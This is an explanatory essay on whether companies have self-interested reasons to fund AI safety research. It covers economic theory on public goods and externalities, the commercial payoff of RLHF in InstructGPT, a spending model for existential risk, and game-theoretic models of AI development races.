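# Should organisations fund AI safety research out of self-interest? The arguments and the evidence on corporate spending

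## What corporate AI safety funding is, and what enlightened self-interest means

Corporate AI safety funding is the money, staff time, computing power and access that companies contribute to research on making artificial intelligence less harmful. The obvious funders are developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Deployers, the far larger group of organisations that use a developer's model in their own products or operations, could also contribute, as could firms that supply, insure or invest in developers or deployers. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the public can count on companies to fund this research, and whether the companies would gain from doing so. Many supporters of such funding appeal to enlightened self-interest, which means acting for the common good because one expects to gain from it in the long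 run.

### Safety research and alignment research

Safety research aims to find, measure or reduce the harm AI systems may cause, whether through misuse, accident or their own conduct. One example is an uplift study, which researchers use to measure how much a model would help someone trying to make, say, a biological weapon. They typically give two groups of volunteers the same harmless stand-in task, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each gets. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, count such studies among the most urgent work on biological and chemical security. The study doesn't change the model, but a developer can use the measurement to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

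Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Developers commonly train a model by asking people to judge its answers and rewarding the answers they prefer, which works only if the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a technique called debate for cases where they cannot. A second system, often a copy of the first, challenges the answer, the first system defends it, and a human supervisor decides which side won. The supervisor can then train the model on that verdict, even if they cannot check the answer directly.

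AI safety involves more than alignment, because a model that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user is a criminal. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, whereas an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people cause harm, doesn't bring in sales by itself. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) observed that alignment work matters commercially as well as for safety, so they advised governments and other public-interest funders to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

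Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They also show that many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems or for a branch of safety engineering. The Singapore document covers only technical work, not policy research. It divides that work into risk assessment, safer development, control of systems after release, and societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures that happen anyway.

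Reported safety spending depends on where a company draws the boundary. A company that includes its privacy engineers will report a larger safety budget than a rival with identical staff that leaves them out. A loose boundary also allows safetywashing, which is presenting work as safety progress when it mainly improves capability or reputation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) records that critics have made this charge against treating benchmark scores and simulated attacks as stand-ins for ethical standards.

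### What companies can give, and whose money it is

The most direct form of support is employing researchers. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argued that developers are unusually well placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. It conceded that they have no such advantage in many other kinds of research, particularly theoretical work that may not fit any one company's plans. This is the usual reason for giving cash grants to researchers at universities and non-profit institutes.

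Outside researchers need some things that cash cannot buy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and notes that the top companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. No ordinary research grant would let a university rebuild such a model to study it. Companies can therefore give computing credits, which are free or discounted time on their machines, or access to models and data. Access may cost the company little money, but the researcher may find something embarrassing, or a trade secret may leak. The report accepts that developers have legitimate reasons for keeping their training data private, but adds that secrecy can also conceal bad practice.

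Companies can also contribute to a pooled fund, in which several organisations provide the money and a separate body awards the grants. The UK AI Security Institute set up one such fund, the Alignment Project, whose backers include governments, philanthropies and companies.

Company money is easy to confuse with the money of people who grew rich from the company. In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) wrote that an executive who gives away personal income acts as a principal, while one who gives away the firm's money acts as the agent of its owners. By this distinction, a founder's donation to a safety charity is personal, as is an employee's gift of salary or shares. A company-linked foundation is harder to classify. The company or its founders supply the endowment, and its value may still rise and fall with the company's share price, but the trustees must spend it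 on the foundation's own purposes. Personal and foundation gifts are evidence of what the givers believe, but little evidence of whether the company finds safety research worth buying. Adding them to corporate budgets therefore overstates the case for self-interest.

The possible payers have different things at stake:

- Developers control the models and employ many of the people who understand them.
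- Deployers face the customers. Bengio and Kankanhalli's group report that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, are holding back adoption.
- Cloud and chip companies sell to many developers at once, so they have reason to care about the health of the whole market. Some safety research also needs their hardware, such as work on mechanisms by which a company could prove it was keeping its commitments without revealing its secrets.
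- Insurers pay when an insured risk goes wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises the possibility of a mandatory scheme, run by a mutual or a joint association of insurers, that would in effect make its members partners in safety research.
- Investors may own shares in several competing developers, and an accident at one could hurt them all.

These interests can differ within a single supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model in which several rival firms build on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider might invest too little because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. Real markets may behave differently, but the result is a reason to be wary of any argument that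 treats the industry as a single funder with a single interest.

### From Tocqueville to Friedman and his critics

The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville gave the classic description of enlightened self-interest in the second volume of *Democracy in America*, published in 1840. He reported that Americans seldom praised virtue for its beauty. They said it was useful, and that a person who gave up some time and property for the common welfare would be better off for it. Tocqueville called this "interest rightly understood". He noted that Montaigne had said something similar long before, but thought the idea suited an age in which people would pursue their own advantage whatever moralists told them.

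Tocqueville wrote that the principle produced "no great acts of self-sacrifice", though it did prompt small daily acts of self-denial. It also depended on education, because people had to understand their long-run interest before they could follow it. In the next chapter he added that some sacrifices are never rewarded in this world, and he looked to religion for those. A company has a similar problem with any safety project whose benefits would arrive after its managers have left, or would go to strangers. If Tocqueville was right about people, self-interest would probably support steady, modest spending on safety more readily than a decision to hold back a lucrative product.

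Friedman's essay of 1970 is often read as the opposite of all this, which is not quite fair to it. He argued that executives work for the owners, and that the owners generally want as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the firm's interest or the law requires is in effect taxing the shareholders, customers or employees and deciding alone how to use the proceeds. But Friedman had no objection to spending that pays in the long run. A large employer in a small town might improve the town's amenities because this would attract good workers and reduce theft. He called it "hypocritical window dressing" to describe such spending as social responsibility, and then declined to condemn even that, since the goodwill was good for business. (Tocqueville had noticed the reverse habit. His Americans sometimes acted from plain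 generosity and preferred to explain it as self-interest.)

On Friedman's terms, then, a developer may fund as much safety research as its owners can expect to profit from. He also allowed that owners may set up an organisation for a purpose other than profit, such as a hospital or a school, and that its manager should then serve that purpose. This exception matters for AI because OpenAI, for one, justifies its safety research as critical to its mission. Friedman also doubted that executives know how to solve social problems, since companies don't hire them for their knowledge of subjects such as inflation. This objection applies less well to AI safety, because a developer knows a good deal about the faults of its own models, often before anyone outside does, though it has no comparable expertise in how much risk other people ought to bear.

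The opposing tradition holds that managers should also answer to stakeholders, meaning employees, customers, suppliers, neighbours and others with a stake in what the firm does. Zingales, in *Friedman’s Principle, 50 years Later*, traces the dispute to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle argued for the shareholders and E. Merrick Dodd for the wider group in the *Harvard Law Review*. Stakeholder theory has never become a single doctrine, and Phillips, Barney and colleagues, in *Stakeholder Theory*, acknowledge that no attempt to define its limits has been generally accepted. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, publicly rejected the primacy of shareholder value. Meaghe, writing in the *Financial Times* a year later, thought that business practice still lagged behind what businesses said.

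Friedman and stakeholder theorists disagree less about safety research than their rhetoric suggests. Both can approve a project that will repay its cost, but they disagree about one that would protect the public and lose money.

### Profitable, obligatory, or actually done

The claim that companies should fund AI safety research can mean that doing so would benefit them, or that they owe it to society. People who make the claim often also assume that companies will fund it. In *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation*, Donaldson and Preston (1995) found similar confusion in the management literature, where scholars had defended stakeholder theory as an accurate description of firms, as a route to good results and as a moral position. Donaldson and Preston argued that these defences need different kinds of evidence and have different implications.

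Data on sales, avoided losses and the cost of the work could in principle settle whether safety research is profitable. The claim that firms have a duty to fund it is a moral one, so poor returns would not refute it, just as a factory has a duty not to poison a river even if filters are expensive. The claim that firms will fund it is a prediction, which can be checked against their budgets and conduct.

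None of these implies another. Managers can pass up a profitable project because the profit would come too late to help them, and a founder with strong convictions can push through an unprofitable one. Bengio and Kankanhalli's group say that it is in every company's interest to collaborate on certain safety research, that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If all three claims are right, either companies do not see their interest or something keeps them from acting on it.

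### Why the payer may not get the benefit

Economists call something a public good if everyone can use it once it exists, whether or not they paid for it. A published safety method comes close. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new test for dangerous behaviour costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million. The total saving is $20 million, twice the cost. But a developer that pays alone spends $10 million to save $4 million. That $4 million is its private return, the part of the benefit that goes to whoever paid. If all five split the bill, each pays $2 million and comes out ahead. Each would do better still by letting the other four pay, which is called free-riding. If enough developers decide to free-ride, nobody develops the test.

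This outcome depends on the figures. A developer large enough to save $12 million by itself would pay for the test, and the others would benefit without paying. It might also keep the test secret, which would protect its advantage over rivals but prevent others from using it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that the conditions for underfunding occur mainly in exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others.

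An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares many potential harms from AI to those from pollution and tobacco, where society bears costs that the producer does not. The 2026 edition gives the example of a system that lets people make sexual images of someone without consent. This harms the victim but need not appear in the developer's accounts. A firm that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such harm, even if it calculates those losses perfectly. However, the 2025 edition also notes that releasing risky models can damage a company's reputation and its users' trust, which may give it stronger reasons to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. That edition found a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so its argument rested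 on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

The alignment tax is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, gives the example of a system that learns by acting in the world, where adding controls against unsafe behaviour costs more than letting it explore freely. The essay contrasts these taxes with "windfalls", where progress on safety and commercial success go together. Much of the disagreement about corporate funding is about how much safety research is a tax and how much is a windfall.

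These ideas have led to three positions. The self-interest view is that paying for safety research serves the company's long-run interest. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* goes furthest, claiming that alignment research is probably key to keeping a competitive edge. The underfunding view is that competition defeats that interest, because the firm that pays bears the cost and the delay while rivals and the public get much of the benefit. The distortion view concerns how the money affects the research. *Who aligns the alignment researchers* argues that organisations which need capital for safety work will feel pressure to build more capable systems to get it. Someone who holds this view could accept that companies spend generously and still object to what they fund.

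## The case that funding safety research pays

Supporters of the self-interest view expect a company to recover its spending on safety research in several ways. The research may make its products more useful, prevent an expensive incident, attract customers and staff, or give the company early influence over technical standards. It may also spare the company losses from a rival's serious accident. The best-documented benefit is a more useful product, because OpenAI used one line of alignment research directly in a product it sold.

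### How alignment research became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way to train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later applied it to GPT-3, a large language model that businesses could build into other software through OpenAI's online service, or API. GPT-3 had been trained to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it often failed to do what users asked. A user who wanted the Moon landing explained to a six-year-old might get the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. After retraining, InstructGPT's answer was that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back (Axios, *An AI to follow instructions*, 2022).

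Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the method in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answer a person would prefer.
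3. The team adjusted the language model by trial and error so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

The team then asked contractors to compare answers to prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. The contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The retraining took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, though this leaves out the wages of the contractors and researchers. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment would be better value than training larger models.

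The method lowered scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss known as an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the process removed most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues thought the size of the tax mattered for safety as well as sales, since developers might not adopt a technique with a high one.

OpenAI made updated InstructGPT models the default on its API in January 2022. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had used its alignment research in a product, after several years of such work. OpenAI published no sales figures with the raters' comparison of the models, so the evidence of a commercial return is indirect. The raters were contractors whom OpenAI had hired and instructed, although a second group, who had produced none of the training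 data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Still, OpenAI presumably expected customers to prefer the retrained models when it made them the default.

### Fewer costly incidents

A company can also gain from research that never improves a product, if it prevents an incident the company would have to pay for. Together with the product gains, this gives a simple private test. The company should fund a project if:

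(fall in the yearly chance of an incident × the company's own loss) + yearly product gains > yearly cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer faces a 3% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $10 billion in lost sales, compensation and repairs. A research programme that lowered the chance to 2% would be worth $100 million a year, which is 1% of $10 billion. If the same research also made the model more reliable and brought in $30 million of extra profit, the developer should pay up to $130 million a year for it. A $10 billion loss is plausible for a leading developer. Anthropic had about $35 billion in revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 and roughly $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's prospectus.

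A deployer can apply the same test to smaller sums. For example, a bank might use a developer's model to answer customers and arrange payments. It might estimate a 5% chance each year of a serious run of wrong payments, which would cost it $400 million. A programme to test its system would cut that chance to 3%, saving an expected $8 million a year. Staff would also spend less time checking the model's work, saving another $3 million. The bank should therefore pay up to $11 million a year for the programme. It would probably refuse to spend $50 million a year on fixing the fault in the model itself, even if the fix would benefit all the developer's other customers. It could complain to the developer or change supplier instead.

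The fall in probability is hard to estimate because serious AI incidents of any one kind are rare. A company therefore has little data from which to tell a fall of one percentage point from a fall of a tenth of a point. In the developer's example, that difference would reduce the benefit from $100 million to $10 million. Delay also reduces the benefit. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 million that arrives in five years is worth about $62 million today. However, a company should pay more than the test implies to avoid a loss large enough to bankrupt it, because bankruptcy would also end its later profits.

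Anthropic told prospective investors that the market will reward reliable and secure AI systems, but it also called the returns on its safety investments unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Both statements can be true, because a company may have good reason to expect a benefit even if it can't measure it well.

The test counts only the company's own loss. If the incident did $50 billion of damage and the developer bore $10 billion of it, the same research would be worth $500 million a year to everyone and $100 million to the developer. Limited liability can widen the gap, because a company can't pay out more than it has. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) found that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus.

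### Trust, recruits and standards

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, argues that "safety enables trust, which is a prerequisite for progress". In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he compares AI with air travel. People board aircraft without worrying because decades of work have made flying safe, and airlines would otherwise have far fewer passengers. By the same reasoning, a hospital or bank that trusts a model will use it for more valuable tasks, so safety research adds to revenue even if no customer asks about it.

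The analogy helps his case less than it seems to, because airlines did not earn that confidence through private investment alone. Governments certify aircraft and investigate crashes, and passengers hear about crashes whether or not the airline wants them to. AI buyers have a harder time telling careful developers from those that only claim to be careful. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* says Anthropic's published safety research and unusual governance made it the default choice for customers in finance, law, defence and healthcare. Inter Capital is an investment firm writing about a company that was preparing to sell shares, so its claim is better evidence of investors' hopes than of customers' reasons for buying.

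Safety research may also help a company to recruit. Some people with rare skills care a great deal about the risks of AI and would rather work where they or their colleagues can study them. Losing such people is expensive. Thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $6.6 million per employee, although this average doesn't show what any one person adds. Several resignations in 2026 suggest that companies do risk losing such people. The State of AI, a website covering the industry, describes two at Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left warning that the world was in peril, and Jacob Coxon left saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Yet Sharma already had a safety research job at a company that funded a good deal of such work. Funding may attract people like him, but it won't necessarily keep them if they come to distrust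 the company's other decisions.

The argument about standards is that regulators, insurers and large customers will eventually want a way to check AI systems, and will tend to adopt a method that already exists. A developer that has spent years on testing can offer its own tests, which its systems would already pass and its rivals would have to adapt to. The AI Underwriting Company, which is in Ralston's portfolio, is trying something similar by developing insurance standards for AI agents. Developers gain an advantage over rivals this way only if their work is ready before a standard is settled. The chance to set the standard also gives them a reason to favour tests that their own products do well on, so the public gains only if the tests are good.

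### Protection from a rival's accident

A serious accident at one developer could hurt the others. Customers might postpone purchases, and a government might restrict every company's releases while it investigated. Ralston warns that unless companies reduce the risks of AI, the acceleration the industry wants will stall. Anthropic warned more broadly in its prospectus that misaligned systems could erode the trust that complex economies depend on, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*.

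This gives a developer a selfish reason to publish its safety methods, even though rivals will use them for free. In another invented example, a rival's accident would cost the developer $4 billion in sales. A published method that lowered the yearly chance of such an accident by one percentage point would then be worth $40 million a year to the developer. Free-riding looks less like a loss in this case because the developer wants its rivals to use the method, though it would still prefer that someone else had paid for it.

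Helping rivals avoid accidents may not benefit a company, however. Customers who lose faith in one developer may move to another, so a company with a good safety record might gain sales from a rival's accident. The argument is strongest for accidents so bad that customers or governments stop distinguishing between companies. A developer that expects only small, embarrassing failures has less reason to help its rivals avoid them.

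### Selling safety to other companies

Ralston would go further and sell safety as a product. His Safe AI Fund invests in for-profit start-ups, including Lucid Computing, which offers cryptographic proof of where in the world an AI model is running, and Chimera Cybersecurity, which uses AI to defend small businesses from attacks. He points to cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that supports the internet economy. Companies, he argues, can't introduce new products on a large scale unless users, partners and regulators trust their systems to be secure. Supporters of such start-ups add that a research group funded by grants can spend years on a problem that nobody has, whereas a start-up soon learns from its sales whether anyone will pay for its solution.

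Selling safety research as a product also avoids some of the public goods problem. The seller can refuse to supply companies that haven't paid, so it can recover its research costs from many customers, none of whom would have funded all the research alone. The bank in the earlier example might pay $5 million a year for a monitoring tool that cost $50 million to develop. But companies that don't buy the tool stay unprotected, as do the people they might harm.

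Ralston has a stake in the argument, since his fund makes money if its start-ups do. But he acknowledges that profit alone is unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems and permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance. He wants public investment, international cooperation and sustained research to address those. Cybersecurity customers pay to protect themselves, so the comparison applies much better to tools that protect the buyer than to research that protects other people.

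### What a purely selfish person should pay

The largest estimates of the value of safety are based on how much people would give up to stay alive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the value that American government agencies apply when writing safety rules, about $10 million for each death prevented. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head, which Jones puts at about $85,000. If the danger were twenty years away, people could spread the payment over that time at $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP, assuming the spending removed all the risk.

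Since it almost certainly wouldn't, Jones allows for how well the spending works. His quick estimate is:

effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The risk is a 1% chance of extinction over the next two decades. $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The result is roughly the share of GDP to spend each year.

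The full model has more assumptions. The baseline is a single 1% risk, ten years away, and spending can remove at most half of it. A full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones solves for the share of GDP that a selfish person would want everyone to spend each year, then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
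| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| Some concern for one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he had chosen. On purely selfish grounds, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did little to reduce it. In his altruistic version, which also counts one future generation as large as the present population, the average rose to 18.4% (last row of the table). In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount was at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

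The percentages from the full model look too high on Jones's own figures, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The equations seem to include the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption are included, the best level of spending in the baseline case falls to zero, because spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000.

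The argument can still hold after this correction, but it depends much more on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Jones's baseline assumes that removing risk is extremely expensive. If well-chosen research could lower the risk from 1% to 0.99%, it would be worth $1,000 to each American and about $340 billion to the country. A government could justify a very large programme on those terms without counting any benefit to future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

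### Why a company would pay less

Jones's selfish person stands in for a whole population that shares the cost. Suppose that research that lowers the risk to 0.99% costs $100 billion (an invented figure). Divided among 340 million Americans, that is about $300 each for a benefit of $1,000, so even the most selfish should vote for it. But nobody would pay the $100 billion alone to receive $1,000 worth of safety. A country can solve this problem with taxes, whereas a company cannot make its rivals or the public contribute.

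A company also has less to lose than a country does. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion. If extinction would wipe out that value, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points would protect an expected $200 million. The same cut is worth $340 billion to Americans, or 1,700 times as much. The company should not pay $1 billion for the cut just to protect its own value, but the spending could make sense if the research also improved its products or prevented smaller incidents.

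Shareholders could tell the company to consider the risk to their lives as well as the value of their shares. If 100,000 did so, at $1,000 each, this would add $100 million, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the benefit to the country. Jones doesn't claim that his result describes what companies will do. He writes that the actions of AI developers have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. His calculation therefore gives companies a rather weak reason to fund this research voluntarily, although it is a strong argument that someone should fund it.

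### Research without product value

Critics object that profit will favour only the safety research that improves a product. InstructGPT partly supports this objection, because the commercial product gained more in usefulness than in protection for third parties. Its training data came largely from customers' requests, and Ouyang and colleagues let the model give harmful answers when a user asked for them, which they called perhaps its greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers also warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse.

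Defenders of the self-interest view can reply that companies are bad at predicting which research will have product value. A company that judged the early work on simulated robots by its sales prospects might well have cancelled it. A company that wants the next RLHF should therefore support a fairly wide range of alignment research and accept that much of it will earn nothing. Methods can also prove useful beyond their first purpose. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers could use RLHF to make a model refuse harmful requests, and that several proposals for controlling far more capable systems rely on it.

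The private test gives a different answer because it doesn't require research to have product value. A developer should fund an uplift study, for example, if the results would help prevent a disaster for which the company would have to pay. The test therefore justifies more research than the critics allow, but not work whose benefits would go almost entirely to outsiders or arrive too late to affect the company's accounts. Some of the most important research seems to be of this kind, judging by Ralston's own list of problems that profit won't solve.

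## The case that competition leads firms to spend too little

Suppose that a study of how AI agents fail would cost $20 million and be worth $10 million to each of five developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but each would gain $6 million if all five split the cost equally. Any three could also split the cost and still profit, so each of the five has a reason to hold back and hope that three others will pay.

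The developers could agree that nobody pays for the study unless everybody does. Any developer that refused would then lose the study, and with it a gain of $6 million. But the agreement works only if the others would abandon the study after one refusal, even though they would profit from continuing it.

Now suppose that the five developers compete for the same customers, and that the researchers who would run the study could instead help release the next model a month sooner. A developer that funds the study then loses sales to the free-riders, in addition to the money it spends. Most of the arguments for the underfunding view are about these lost sales.

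### Why markets might fail to make AI safe

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, start from the fact that most industries sell reasonably safe products. Customers who can judge safety pay less for dangerous goods, courts make sellers compensate the people they injure, and regulators set minimum standards. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't keep cutting safety to the point where their drugs are barely worth making. The researchers think this is probably because customers, courts and regulators make drug companies bear much of the cost of their failures.

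They give several reasons why the same pressures may be weaker for AI. Buyers can't inspect a complex model any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor method if an accident might be irreversible. The developer may not understand the risk either, so an overconfident one will spend too little even if it means well. Much of the harm also falls on outsiders, such as defendants when a court buys a biased tool for pre-trial decisions.

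Regulation could correct some of this, but regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, and developers can move to another country. Askell and colleagues also consider a sudden leap in capability. A company that got years ahead of its rivals this way might have little reason to fear unhappy customers or later lawsuits.

Some of this has changed since 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes new transparency rules in the European Union, South Korea and California, and safety frameworks that about a dozen developers have published. But it also reports that no standardised external audits check whether developers follow their frameworks, and that policymakers have little information about how companies test their systems. It notes an argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk management. Buyers and regulators therefore know more than they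 did, but probably not enough to reward careful developers reliably.

An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, gave an extreme version of the externality argument. A developer could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the economy, but would never have to pay compensation if the same AI caused human extinction. The expert added that this also endangers the employees of every other developer. If so, developers share an interest in restraint, but none of them can secure it alone.

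### When rivals would cooperate

Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. The table gives an invented example with two developers. Each number is what one developer earns, depending on its own conduct and its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 2 |
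| Developer is careless | 12 | 4 |

A developer earns 2 more by being careless, whatever its rival does. Both developers are therefore careless and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had been careful.

Now suppose that customers punish a developer that stands out as careless, so that the 12 falls to 9. The best choice then depends on trust. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, being careful pays when:

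10p + 2(1 − p) > 9p + 4(1 − p)

This holds when p is more than two-thirds, so a developer will be careful if it is 80% sure that its rival will be, but not if it is only 50% sure. The rival makes the same calculation, so if either developer loses trust in the other, it may become careless, as the other feared.

Cooperation becomes more likely if developers trust each other more or if their payoffs change in any of four ways. Askell and colleagues list these as a larger reward when all developers are careful, a smaller loss for a developer that is careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result when everyone is careless. They recommend joint safety research partly because it would affect several of these factors at once. It might make safety cheaper, and it would show each company what the others were working on. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate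 AI Safety Risks* (2025) likewise proposes that leading developers coordinate their safety research to avoid a race to the bottom.

Other industries have tried to cooperate on safety, with mixed success. American nuclear operators set up a body that inspects plants and spreads good practice, and the chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, and suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

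Their argument depends on at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they admit that there may not be one. A late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Anthropic began more than five years after OpenAI and still became one of its main rivals, so a late start clearly doesn't rule out success. However, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* points out that high fixed costs, low marginal costs and network effects tend to create competitive pressure against safety spending. AI development certainly has the high fixed costs. Being early plausibly gives today's developers a moderate advantage, but so far it doesn't seem to give them an overwhelming one.

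Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but they use the assumption to study a bad case. They warn that people who treat companies as purely profit-driven may help to make them so.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

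In a model of an AI race, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When differences in skill mostly decide the race, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

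s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, where taking fewer safety precautions improves a team's chance of winning. If teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity (how much each minds a rival winning), and μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding who wins. With e and μ both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so adding three rivals raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%. Each team is less likely to win, so it cares less about the disaster it would cause if it did. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

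Armstrong and colleagues also derive one formula for teams that know only their own capability and another for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster under all three formulas when enmity is at its maximum.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
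| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More information generally makes the race more dangerous. A leader that sees a close rival behind it gives up safety to stay ahead, while a leader that doesn't know its position has less reason to. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two.

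These results assume that competition ends once one team reaches the finishing line. That doesn't describe ordinary competition between today's developers, who release one AI model after another and share the market. It would fit better if one developer built a system that improved itself too quickly for the others to catch up. The theoretical model also assumes that teams trade safety for speed at a fixed rate, so it leaves out research that would let every team improve safety with less loss of speed.

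Later models support the finding about rivals more clearly than the one about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms may race for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. They find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they cannot see each other's capabilities, because firms trying to hold each other back need to know what the other is doing. Secrecy helped in the 2013 model, probably because its teams had no agreement to keep.

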